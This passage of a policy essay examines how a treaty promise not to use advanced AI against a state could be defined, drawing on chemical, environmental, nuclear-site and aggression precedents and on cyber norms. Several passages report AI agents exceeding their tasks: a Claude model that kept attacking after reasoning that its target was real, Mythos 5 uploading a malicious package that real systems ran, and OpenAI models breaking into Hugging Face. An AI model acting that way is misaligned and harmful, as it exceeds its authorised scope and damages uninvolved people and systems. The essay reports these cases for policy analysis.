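The promise would also have to define when an accident becomes a use. An accident could reasonably count as a use if the assurer fails to stop once it knows what is happening, or if it takes advantage of the result. If an American agency had learned about the Medicare files and asked OpenAI for a copy, the intrusion would have become partly an act of the United States.

Recklessness is harder to judge, as Anthropic's cases show. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 generated reasoning that identified its target as real but kept attacking. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. A promise between states is about what governments decide, so how an attack is classified depends on what the people who launched the agent knew or should have known, even if the model's reasoning makes the attack look deliberate.

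More is known now about how AI agents behave than in spring 2026. In July Anthropic attributed its incidents mostly to operational failure, but by September it was calling its models' actions misaligned. Its researchers had edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. An army that released such an agent on a live network could hardly claim to be surprised if it went beyond its target.

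### Whose acts count

International law has rules on when a state is responsible for someone's conduct, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as its army and intelligence services, even when they disobey orders. It is also responsible for private people and companies when they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct that it later adopts as its own. The rules contain no general requirement of intent. Whether intent matters depends on the obligation in question, so an AI non-use assurance has to deal with accidents explicitly.

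Most actors are easy to classify under these rules. An intelligence service's agent counts, and so does a contractor carrying out a government order. A company acting for itself does not. The nationality of the AI is irrelevant. The 2025 espionage campaign that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran with Anthropic's coding tool was not an American operation, even though the model was American.

Such accidents can also happen in government laboratories. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a similar incident during tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. If an agent being tested there broke into a foreign ministry, Britain would probably be responsible, even though the institute had no hostile purpose. The accident duty should therefore cover the state's own agents. It should also require the state to make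 its companies report and clean up accidents, because the affected state has little leverage over a foreign company.

The general rules leave a gap when the assurer helps someone else attack. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had acted unlawfully by arming and training the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. It did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' own abuses, because the evidence did not show that the United States had "effective control" over the operations in which they occurred. By that standard, an assurer could give its best AI to a militia or an ally, let the recipient choose the targets, and truthfully say that it had not attacked anyone.

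The promise could close this gap by forbidding the assurer to supply AI for a covered act against the recipient, or to keep supplying it after learning of such an act. A ban on sharing AI with any country that might one day quarrel with the recipient would go too far, because few powerful states would stop equipping their allies in return for another country's restraint.

### Whose injury counts

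If only attacks on the government counted, the assurer could use AI to cut power to the recipient's ministries by shutting down a private power company, without breaking its promise. But if any injury to any citizen counted, the assurer would break its promise by using AI to catch one of the recipient's citizens smuggling drugs through the assurer's airport.

Territory is a reasonable starting point. The promise could protect people, public bodies and firms inside the recipient state, including foreign-owned firms, and leave citizens abroad to the ordinary law of the country they are in. It would also need to cover a few things outside the state's borders, such as embassies and government data on foreign servers. Ownership would be a poor guide, since a local hospital may belong to foreign investors and a local company may own a mine on another continent.

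Forces abroad are the most contentious addition. If the recipient sends troops to fight beside the assurer's enemy, the assurer will not promise to keep its AI-guided weapons away from them. The nuclear promise has an exception for states that attack in alliance with a nuclear power, and an AI promise would probably need a similar one. Drafters could protect the recipient's ships and soldiers abroad until they join a war against the assurer or its allies. A broader exception, for any country in a military alliance with a rival, would let the assurer cancel the protection whenever it objected to the recipient's allies.

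### Intent, target and effect

Suppose the assurer's intelligence service releases AI-run malware to disable a hostile state's ministries, but the malware spreads to the recipient state and shuts down hospitals there. Whether this was an act "against" the recipient depends on whether the promise defines such acts by the assurer's intent, its target or the effects. These tests also give different answers in three other cases.

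| Case | Intended to harm the recipient? | Aimed at a system in the recipient state? | Harmed the recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware meant for another state shuts down the recipient's hospitals | No | No | Yes |
| Agents attack the recipient's power grid and fail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agents destroy the recipient's tax records in a data centre abroad | Yes | No | Yes |
| An agent doing research for the assurer's health ministry breaks into the recipient's statistics portal | No | Yes | Slightly |

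An effect test covers the hospitals but not the failed attack on the grid, and a state should be able to complain about an attack even if it fails. A target test is the easiest to check, because investigators can often see which machines an agent went after, but it omits the tax records and includes the stray research agent. An intent test gives the most natural answer in the last three cases, but intent is the hardest of the three to prove, and the test doesn't cover the hospitals.

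The best definition starts with intent and adds recklessness. An act would count if the assurer meant to harm the recipient, whatever the target and whether or not the act succeeded. It would also count if the assurer deliberately attacked someone else when it knew, or should have known, that serious harm was likely to spread to the recipient. Treaties define the threshold for serious harm in various ways. The target would then serve mainly as evidence of intent. For example, an assurer whose agents spent a week inside the recipient's grid controls would struggle to claim that it meant no harm.

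Under this definition the hospitals usually count. Malware that copies itself from network to network has done damage far beyond where it started. In 2017 NotPetya, which Western governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine and disrupted companies around the world. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Anthropic's tests. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it during the roughly one hour it was available. One belonged to a security company that the model had never targeted.

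The assurer would have to accept some limits on its operations against third countries, such as using only malware that checks its location before doing damage. Some harm would still reach the recipient. If an unforeseeable fault in one hospital's network defeated a well-tested location check, the assurer would not have broken its promise, but it would have to notify the recipient immediately and help with repairs.

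## Drafting by technology, purpose, effect or target

Suppose the two states have agreed which AI systems count, how large a part AI must play and what makes an act hostile to the recipient. They still have to write the sentence that forbids something. Treaties offer four kinds of definition, which differ in the feature that brings an act under the ban:

- A means-based definition covers an act because of the technology behind it. Closing the recipient's port counts because AI agents closed it.
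- A purpose-based definition covers an act because of what a state uses the technology for. The agents may study the port's traffic to plan shipping routes, but not to find a way of closing it.
- An effect-based definition covers an act because of the harm it does, usually above a stated threshold. Closing the port for a month counts, and delaying one ship does not.
- A target-based definition covers an act because of what it is aimed at. Any interference with the port counts if ports are on a protected list.

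Most treaties mix these, and an AI promise probably would too.

### Technology

A promise not to use advanced AI against the recipient is means-based, so it raises the same disputes about thresholds and about how much AI contributed. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses a presumption that could help. The draft would forbid states to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test a system for that ability, the draft also bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would have to prove only that someone had exceeded a measurable limit.

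A non-use promise could borrow the presumption:

> The assurer shall not use against the recipient any AI more capable than the recipient may build. If such AI enters the recipient's protected systems without consent, the assurer shall prove an innocent purpose.

The recipient would need to show only that the agent had been in its systems. The assurer would have to produce the agent's instructions and logs. If these showed that the agent had departed from its instructions, the duty to report and repair accidents would apply instead. But the presumption would not cover AI that never enters the recipient's systems, such as a model that designed a missile.

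The model treaty also shows how a trusted third party could update thresholds as they become outdated. The head of a new international agency could change them immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's council approved it.

### Purpose: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes purpose part of its definition of a chemical weapon. This lets it cover chlorine used to kill people without banning chlorine used to disinfect drinking water. Banning every toxic chemical would have shut down much of industry, and banning only a list of poisons would have encouraged chemists to invent others.

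Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reprinted in NTI's *CWC Text Excerpts*, counts all toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also fit the permitted purpose. The Convention permits four groups of purposes: peaceful uses such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as rocket fuel; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

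The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, calls the first test the general purpose criterion and the second the principle of consistency. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out that the convention never defines "chemical weapons purposes". It defines only the permitted purposes, so an unforeseen hostile purpose is banned automatically. The consistency test gives inspectors something physical to check. A government that says its nerve agent is for testing gas masks could not justify holding fifty tonnes of it.

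The convention also lists chemicals in schedules, which inspectors use to decide what to monitor, but these do not limit the ban. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the schedules. The ban still covered it under the purpose test. Members later added four entries for nerve agents, according to an OPCW briefing. An expert group warns in OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that people could misuse AI to design toxic chemicals with less time and expertise, and that the schedules may not capture future threats.

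The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition has held up better than its ban. Some 193 states have joined, and by 2023 they had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Yet Syria repeatedly used chemical weapons, including chlorine, after joining in 2013. Enforcement failed there, not the definition, since the Syrian government denied the attacks rather than arguing that chlorine dropped from helicopters was exempt because it is also used to clean water.

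The definition's weak point is its list of permitted purposes. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an incapacitating gas, which killed more than a hundred hostages. Russia could call this law enforcement, which is a permitted purpose, and the convention does not mention chemicals of that type by name. Its members did not decide until 2021 that spraying them is inconsistent with law enforcement.

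A version for AI might read:

> The assurer shall not use advanced AI on the recipient's people, institutions or computer systems, except for the purposes listed here, and then only in ways and on a scale consistent with those purposes.

The consistency test carries over well to AI. An agent compiling tourism statistics has no reason to try ten thousand passwords on a water company's controls, whatever its owner says about its purpose. The default also favours the recipient, because the assurer has to fit each use under a permitted heading.

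The analogy fails at the first step. The convention applies its purpose test only to toxic chemicals, which leaves out most of what a factory handles. AI has no equivalent of toxicity, so the sentence above would forbid even a translation app unless an exception permitted it. Drafters would have to write exceptions for trade, diplomacy, research, policing, self-defence and checks on whether the recipient is keeping its commitments. Any of these could be used as law enforcement was in Moscow, and if the list included "national security", the assurer could use it to justify almost anything.

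### Effect: the environmental modification convention

During the Vietnam War, American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the monsoon and turn enemy supply routes to mud. Concern about such methods led to the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), which opened for signature in 1977. The United States and the Soviet Union tabled identical drafts in August 1975, and other governments then negotiated changes, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*.

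Members of the 1976 environmental modification treaty promise to avoid "military or any other hostile use" of techniques for changing the environment that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" as a means of harming another member. A ban on all changes to the environment would have been impractical, since farmers and dam builders make them every day. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists three conditions in *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026): the purpose must be hostile, another member must suffer damage, and the effects must pass the threshold.

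Several delegations asked during the negotiations what the threshold meant, and the answers went into a separate set of Understandings:

| Word | Agreed meaning |
|---|---|
| Widespread | An area of several hundred square kilometres |
| Long-lasting | A period of months, or about a season |
| Severe | Serious or significant harm to people, or to a country's resources and other assets, or major disruption of them |

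Any one of the three is enough. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from the same year, uses almost the same words but joins them with "and". *A Sleeping Giant?*, a 2024 article by Jarose in the American Journal of International Law, compares the two. Under the Protocol, the damage must be widespread, long-term and severe all at once, and "long-term" means a decade or more, although the text doesn't give a number. According to the Protocol's drafting records, even the battlefield destruction in France during the First World War would fall outside the ban. The threshold with "or" is therefore fairly low, while hardly any war would reach the Protocol's.

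The Understandings are not part of the treaty's text, and lawyers still disagree about their status. Argentina protected itself by declaring that it interpreted the threshold according to the Understandings (United Nations Treaty Series, 1987). Drafters of an AI promise could avoid this uncertainty by putting the numbers in the promise itself.

Critics have objected to the threshold from the start. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat wanted to ban every technique for changing the environment for military purposes, and complained that the treaty did not cover techniques with more limited effects. For example, a hostile state that dried out fifty square kilometres of another's farmland for three weeks would break the treaty only if the damage was severe. States tried to clarify or delete the threshold during the negotiations and at later conferences, but never reached consensus.

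Goldblat also complained that the Understandings give far-fetched examples, such as artificial earthquakes and tsunamis. Later commentators judged the whole treaty by these examples, and one called it a "toothless tiger". Jarose replies that the negotiators chose extreme cases because these would always break the treaty, and that milder ones could too. A Swedish delegate had warned at the time that the list would make the threshold look higher than it was. Jarose's reading fits the text better, and members moved towards it in 1992, when they agreed that hostile use of herbicides could count, but by then the misreading had lasted for years. If an AI promise gave only nationwide blackouts as examples, the assurer could make a two-day port closure look permitted.

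The ENMOD treaty's 78 members have held only two review conferences, in 1984 and 1992, and in 2013 fewer than ten supported a third. Complaints go to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. Nobody can say whether the treaty has prevented anything, because states never developed the weapons it is best known for banning.

Adapted to AI, the promise would be:

> The assurer shall not make military or any other hostile use of advanced AI that has, or is intended to have, widespread, long-lasting or severe effects as the means of harming the recipient.

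The words "or is intended to have" are not in ENMOD, which applies only when damage occurs. Without them, a failed attack on the power grid would be allowed.

The threshold would need new units, since malware can't be measured in square kilometres. Suppose the parties count an outage as widespread if it affects 100,000 people and as long-lasting if it continues for a week. The assurer's agents could then close the port for six days, let it reopen, and close it again. To prevent this, the parties should agree to add together the effects of related acts over, say, a year. The threshold would still miss harm that nobody can measure in people or days, such as the theft of a negotiating position.

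### Target: nuclear sites in India and Pakistan

In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed to refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to," a nuclear installation in the other country (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2017). The clause also forbids either side to encourage or take part in such an action, directly or indirectly. Because it doesn't specify a weapon, it covers attacks by a bomb, a saboteur or an AI agent, and investigators would not need to establish how much AI contributed.

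NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* describes an agreement that protects reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and other sites that hold nuclear fuel or significant amounts of radioactive material. Each government sends the other the latitude and longitude of its sites by 1 January every year, so neither can later claim that it hit one unknowingly.

Handing over such a list would be more dangerous for an AI recipient. A reactor is hard to hide, but a stronger state could use a register of the computers that run a country's power grid to find exactly where to break in. The parties could instead protect categories, such as hospitals and electricity companies, though they would then have more disputes about what belongs in them.

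The agreement has survived several armed clashes. After the terrorist attack at Pahalgam in April 2025, Pakistan said it might suspend all its bilateral agreements with India, ThePrint reported. The two countries fought in May. Some speculated that India had struck a nuclear facility in Pakistan's Kirana Hills. General Anil Chauhan, formerly India's top military officer, has since denied that India targeted it. According to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026), he suggested that a loitering munition, a drone that circles looking for a target, then dives at it, may have come down there by accident after failing to find a radar.

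If Chauhan is right, India kept its promise, because nobody aimed the munition at the facility. The words "aimed at" suit weapons that people point. They suit AI much less well, since an assurer could release a weapon that searches for targets near a protected site and disown whatever it hits. Adding recklessness would close the gap:

> The assurer shall not take or assist any action that is aimed at damaging the recipient's power, water, hospital or banking systems, or that the assurer should know is likely to damage them.

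This sentence does not mention AI, and adding "by means of advanced AI" would only make it weaker.

The Indian and Pakistani record may still be a poor guide to how well such a promise would hold. Both countries have nuclear weapons and vulnerable sites, so each has reason for restraint, whereas a state receiving an AI assurance could not retaliate in kind. Elsewhere, restraint is eroding. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, saw a growing temptation to treat nuclear sites as ordinary military targets, citing the fighting around Ukraine's power plants and the debate about striking Iran. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

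Target lists are also hard to extend. India has repeatedly proposed adding civilian and economic targets, and Pakistan has always refused. The Carnegie Endowment's more modest proposal to add large dams would need only a few changes to the text, but both governments would have to agree to them.

### List or formula: the 1974 Definition of Aggression

Drafters can write any of these kinds of definition as a general formula or as a list of forbidden acts. The United Nations spent 24 years on this choice when it tried to define aggression. Wilmshurst recounts in *Definition of Aggression*, a note for the UN's online law library, that in 1950 the Soviet Union proposed a list under which the first state to commit any of the listed acts would be declared the attacker.

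If aggression is defined by a list of acts, anyone can check an act against the list. Opponents of this approach argued that any list would be incomplete and therefore misleading, since an aggressor could choose an act that was not on it. A general formula can cover acts that nobody foresaw, but its meaning depends on who applies it. In 1951 the UN's International Law Commission decided that a formula was the only practical course, but it failed to write one. Its rapporteur thought that aggression by its nature could not be defined. Some governments wanted no definition at all, because it might limit the UN's freedom to act. The General Assembly finally adopted a definition in 1974, drafted by the fourth special committee set up for the task.

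The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* combines a general formula with a list of acts. Article 1 defines aggression as a state's use of armed force against another state's "sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that breaches the UN Charter. Article 3 lists seven kinds of act, including invasion, bombardment, blockade and sending armed bands across a border. Article 4 allows the Security Council to find that other acts are also aggression.

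Article 2, however, includes a gravity test. Using force first, in breach of the Charter, is initial evidence of aggression, but the Council may decide that the incident was not serious enough. If a border guard fires a few shots at a foreign patrol, for example, the act may match the list without amounting to aggression.

Even with these safeguards, governments disagreed over individual entries. Landlocked states wanted "blockade" to include cutting off their route to the sea. Other states worried that the ban on attacking "marine fleets" would stop coastal states from protecting their fish. The negotiators dealt with both points in separate notes. The entry on armed bands nearly prevented agreement, and it passed only after the negotiators narrowed it from organising and supporting such groups to sending them. States negotiating an AI promise would have the same dispute over whether the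 assurer may supply AI to the recipient's enemies.

The definition was written for the Security Council, which has rarely if ever used it, but others have. In 1986 the International Court of Justice treated the definition's entry on armed bands as customary law. Negotiators drew on the definition when they drafted the crime of aggression for the International Criminal Court, and governments invoked it against Russia over the invasion of Ukraine.

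In the same form, an AI promise would say:

> The assurer shall not use advanced AI against the sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence of the recipient, whether by the acts listed in the annex or by others of similar gravity.

If the assurer decides what is "of similar gravity", the recipient can rely only on the annex. The same is true if the Security Council decides and the assurer is a permanent member. A panel with a neutral chair would make the open part useful, though a powerful assurer might not accept one. Without such a panel, the recipient should concentrate on negotiating the annex before signing, because it will have much less to offer in exchange for new entries once it has dismantled its frontier AI programme.

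### A promise not to attack by any means

The agreement between India and Pakistan suggests a simpler promise not to attack the recipient by any means, with no mention of AI. This is the main alternative to the approaches above, and it is better for serious physical harm. It covers an attack with a missile that AI designed two years earlier, and the assurer cannot evade it by having an officer approve the attack. Investigators need to establish only who attacked, although that is already difficult. The promise also will not go out of date as AI improves.

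The attacked state also has little reason to care about the technology for its own sake, because a strike that sets fire to its port leaves it no better off if human officers planned it than if an AI system did.

One difficulty is that the assurer would give up the use of all its weapons in return for the recipient's restraint in one technology. It would insist on exceptions for self-defence and for wars that the recipient joins. States have made such promises before, and some of those promises have failed disastrously. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, less than two years after signing a non-aggression pact with it.

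The word "attack" raises a deeper difficulty. If it means only armed attack, the promise leaves out spying, propaganda and economic pressure, where superior AI may matter most, but if it means any hostile act, the promise forbids an ordinary tariff. No government will promise to stop trying to sway foreign opinion by any means, because its ambassadors do that whenever they give interviews. It might agree not to have AI agents pose as a million of the recipient's citizens. Mentioning AI is useful here because it separates an alarming form of influence from the kind that states tolerate.

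This suggests dividing the promise by severity. The assurer would promise not to commit grave attacks, whatever the means, and would give up milder hostile acts only when AI agents carry them out. The promise about grave attacks would need no definition of AI. Disputes about thresholds and AI contribution would arise only over the milder acts, where a wrong answer does less harm.

### Does the UN Charter already forbid it?

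Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force, or threaten to use it, against another country's territory or political independence. It mentions no weapons, and the International Court of Justice confirmed in 1996 that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses. An unprovoked missile strike on the recipient's port is therefore already illegal, with or without AI. A sceptic can conclude that an AI promise adds nothing, because states that obey the Charter do not need it and the rest will break the promise too.

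ENMOD is open to the same objection. Jarose notes that an artificial earthquake or tsunami would surely count as force under Article 2(4), so the treaty would be redundant if it covered only such events. She answers that it covers more, including purely economic damage to a state's forests or minerals.

A promise about AI can likewise avoid redundancy by covering acts below the level of force. Most governments understand "force" as armed force, and at the UN's founding conference in 1945 they rejected a Brazilian proposal to include economic measures. They still disagree about which cyber operations qualify. Spying and most propaganda fall outside the article. This works only if the promise names such acts, and one confined to AI-guided missiles would still be almost wholly redundant. Even a promise that names them can overlap with the separate rule against intervention, which already forbids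 states to coerce one another in matters that each may decide freely. The promise adds most where that rule is disputed or does not apply.

It could also add a restriction in wartime. Article 2(4) does not stop a state from defending itself, but members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may "never under any circumstances" use chemical weapons, even against an invader. An AI promise in those terms would go well beyond the Charter. Few assurers would sign it, because they would have to fight without their best systems if the recipient attacked them.

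Another reply is that the promise names a new danger. States have found this worthwhile before, since the Chemical Weapons Convention banned the use of chemical weapons in war even though the Geneva Protocol had done so in 1925. Naming an act makes it harder for a government to argue that the act was not force. Jarose adds that when states agree an act breaks a treaty, they can use that obligation to put diplomatic pressure on the offender, even if the Security Council does nothing. But the chemical convention also required states to destroy their stockpiles and admit inspectors, and a non-use promise on its own does neither. Naming a danger gives little protection when nobody can see whether AI was involved. This reply justifies some diplomatic effort, but not giving up frontier AI.

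Naming one danger in a promise can do harm if it suggests that whatever the promise omits is allowed. To prevent this, the 1974 definition of aggression says that nothing in it enlarges or diminishes the scope of the UN Charter. A promise about AI should include the same clause.

The best legal reply is that the promise links the recipient's protection to its agreement to forgo frontier AI. If the assurer violates Article 2(4), the recipient gains a right to defend itself, but it is not automatically released from a separate agreement to forgo frontier AI. If both commitments are in one treaty, a serious breach by the assurer generally entitles the recipient to suspend its own commitment. The link can also encourage states to join. ENMOD's negotiators chose to protect only members because most of them thought outsiders would otherwise have no incentive to sign.

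The right to withdraw is worth less the later the breach comes. A recipient that stopped its frontier programme last year still has its engineers and perhaps its chips, so its threat to resume is credible. After ten years it may have neither, and it could not rebuild the programme in time to affect the dispute that made it leave. Its right to withdraw would then matter mainly if the assurer feared that other recipients would leave too.

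## Cyberattack

Cyberattack is the only one of the six candidate acts in which AI agents have already carried out most of the work in real operations. But the word covers everything from reading a minister's email to burning out a power station, so if the two states promised only to refrain from "cyberattack", they would argue about which of these the promise covered.

### Five acts under one name

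In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. They had entered the power companies' networks months earlier through infected email attachments. An operation of this kind passes through stages, and a state can stop at any of them:

1. Finding a flaw: the attacker discovers a mistake in the grid's software that would let an outsider in.
2. Gaining access: the attacker uses the flaw, or a stolen password, to enter the network.
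3. Placing code for later use: the attacker leaves malware or a hidden way back in, and for the moment does nothing else.
4. Disrupting a service: the attacker opens the circuit breakers, and the lights stay off until engineers close them again.
5. Causing physical damage: the attacker makes equipment destroy itself. The Stuxnet malware did this to centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by changing the speed at which they spun.

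Finding a software flaw is not a plausible covered act, because it affects nothing in the recipient state and defenders do it every day. If the assurer's hospitals and the recipient's power stations run the same software, a ban on looking for flaws in that software would stop the assurer from protecting its own patients.

Gaining access to another state's computers without damaging or disrupting them is usually spying. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a guide from the European think tank Interface, describes political cyber espionage as something states largely tolerate in peacetime. A promise not to use advanced AI against another state would cover such spying only if it were very broad.

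Almost any version of the promise should cover disruption and physical damage. Interface lists physical disruption among seven "red flags" that should provoke a firm response, partly because a broken turbine can't be fixed by rebooting it and repairs may take months.

Code placed in advance is hard to classify because it does no harm until it is used, and by then a complaint about a broken promise comes too late. American agencies said in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, had kept its access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. They judged that its choice of targets did not fit espionage and that it was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis. China denies involvement.

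Drafters could draw the line by location. The promise could cover placing or keeping access in the control systems that open and close breakers, where a spy has far less reason to be than in the energy ministry's email. A ban on all access that might be used for sabotage would also cover the email, because a foothold there can become a route to the breakers. Covering existing access matters because a powerful assurer may already have code in the control systems when it signs.

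### When a cyber operation is a use of force

The *Tallinn Manual*, first published in 2013, is the best-known attempt to define when a cyber operation breaks the UN Charter's ban on force. Independent experts wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, and it is not binding on states. Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, explains the experts' reasoning in the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*. They concluded that a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that counts as one. They took the phrase "scale and effects" from the International Court of Justice, which used it in 1986 for a different purpose, to decide when an act is grave enough to be an "armed attack" that justifies self-defence.

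The comparison is simple if malware bursts a dam, because a bomb could have done the same. For an operation that breaks nothing, the manual offers factors to weigh. The main ones are:

- Severity: how much harm the operation did, and to what interests.
- Immediacy: how soon the harm appeared, and so how much time there was to prevent it.
- Directness: how short the chain was between the operation and the harm.
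- Invasiveness: how far the operation penetrated systems that were meant to be secure.
- Measurability: whether anyone can count the damage.
- Military character: whether armed forces were involved.
- State involvement: how closely a government was tied to the operation.
- Presumptive legality: whether international law generally allows acts of this kind, as it does propaganda and much economic pressure.

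Severity matters most in Schmitt's scheme. As the Congressional Research Service summarises it, physical harm to people or property is enough by itself to count as force, while minor inconvenience never is. The manual gives no weights for anything in between, and its list of factors is open-ended. Suppose the assurer's agents delete the records of the recipient's largest bank. The harm is severe, immediate and easy to measure, but there is no physical damage, and honest lawyers could disagree about whether it was force.

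Governments also disagree about the threshold, though few dispute that physical destruction can qualify as a use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2023) quotes an American legal adviser who gave a nuclear meltdown, an opened dam and crashed aircraft as examples. By 2022 most governments had not said where the threshold lies, but most of those that had gone into detail had adopted some version of scale and effects. Norway has said that sabotaging a country's banking system may be a use of force if it causes widespread economic effects. The Netherlands endorsed the manual's factors as indications, not binding criteria. France does not rule out that an operation without physical effects could qualify, and gives penetrating its military systems to weaken its defences as a possible example.

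States also differ on how the victim may respond. Most states and the International Court of Justice treat an armed attack as the gravest form of force, so a victim of lesser force has no right to respond with armed force. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force triggers the right of self-defence. France has said that significant economic damage could amount to an armed attack, and Singapore has said that a long outage of critical infrastructure could too, in limited circumstances. Schmitt lists as an unsettled question whether several smaller operations can together count as a use of force or an armed attack.

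All of these disputes also apply to a promise that refers to "force". Each one becomes more serious, because classifying the bank deletion as force may, on the American view, justify a missile strike in response. An assurer will more readily admit that it broke a specific clause about banks than that it gave another country a right to attack it.

### The 2015 norm on critical infrastructure

States have already written a rule about infrastructure without using the word "force". In 2015 a UN expert group agreed eleven norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on members to be guided by them. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm F* reproduces the sixth, which says a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its use in providing services to the public. Meyer (2020), a former Canadian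 ambassador, stresses that the group included all five permanent members of the Security Council, which all have substantial means of attack.

The norm is voluntary and non-binding, and it covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a state that considers an operation lawful can also consider it consistent with the norm. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* objected that Article 2(4) of the UN Charter already banned disruptive and destructive attacks. That overstates the overlap, since many disruptive operations fall short of force, but the wording does make the norm depend on the law it was supposed to supplement.

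The norm also does not define critical infrastructure. Each state designates its own, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm G*, and some keep their lists secret. Interface notes that German law counts only some hospitals, so an attacker who disabled a small one could claim to have respected the norm even if patients died. The American list, by contrast, is too broad. It includes casinos, campgrounds and film studios, as Just Security, a law and policy website, pointed out in 2015, so North Korea's hack of Sony Pictures would count as an attack on critical infrastructure. An AI promise should name the protected services rather than rely on either state's list.

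The norm's most important gap for Volt Typhoon is that it covers only activity that "damages" or "impairs" infrastructure. Dormant code in a grid does neither, so read literally, the norm permits a state to plant code throughout the network and wait.

The UN has been slow to close such gaps. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) describes four years of talks that ended in 2025. Most of the states that spoke wanted to implement the existing norms, while a smaller group, including Russia and Iran, wanted new or legally binding ones. When the chair invited ideas for new norms in 2024, some of the replies concerned AI, but the norms that states proposed did not win enough support to enter the final report. A permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism, took over the discussion in 2026. Two states negotiating a bargain over frontier AI would not need to wait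 for that body.

### What frontier models can do

For most of its history, hacking has been limited by a shortage of skilled people. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* (2026) cites Jon Bateman's research on Russia's cyber campaign in Ukraine, which became much less sophisticated within weeks of the 2022 invasion as the attackers used up what they had prepared. AI agents could remove that limit. The article describes a class of system that could run an entire campaign that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months, and suggests such systems may be feasible before 2030. Frontier models' scores on one security firm's expert-level attack challenges were near zero until mid-2025 and rose to 60 percent by late that autumn.

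The next jump came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in important software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence and separated two skills that the announcement had praised together.

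One skill is exploiting a known flaw to break into a system. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of them of this skill, into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months.

The evidence on the other skill, finding flaws, is harder to interpret. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 262 percent above its 2025 level. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in usage credits, so some of the increase may reflect more searching rather than greater skill. When the model examined curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

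The recipient has reason to worry more about the first skill. Its waterworks and regional hospitals probably run old software with publicly known flaws that nobody has fixed. An attacker who can use each of these flaws to break in within hours does not need to find new ones.

Whether models can beat alert defenders is less certain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) report that the model solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles and was the first to complete a 32-step simulated intrusion. Epoch AI reports that it also completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment in three of ten attempts, where every other model had failed. Csernatoni and Pawlak write that it struggled against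 a hardened, actively defended network, but the technology journalist Tom Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

These results are now a minimum estimate of what AI models can do. Epoch AI's review stops in June 2026, when Anthropic released the modestly stronger Mythos 5, and developers have released more capable models since. The evidence is also no longer limited to laboratory tests. In July, OpenAI's models accidentally broke into Hugging Face by combining stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*.

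Ordinary malware usually has to contact its operators for instructions, and defenders watch for that traffic. Just Security describes small AI models installed on a victim's machine that choose their next actions without that contact, and notes that Google has already seen early versions. Foreign Affairs (2026) warns of agents that embed themselves across critical sectors, lie dormant for long periods, and then delete enough data to halt much of an economy.

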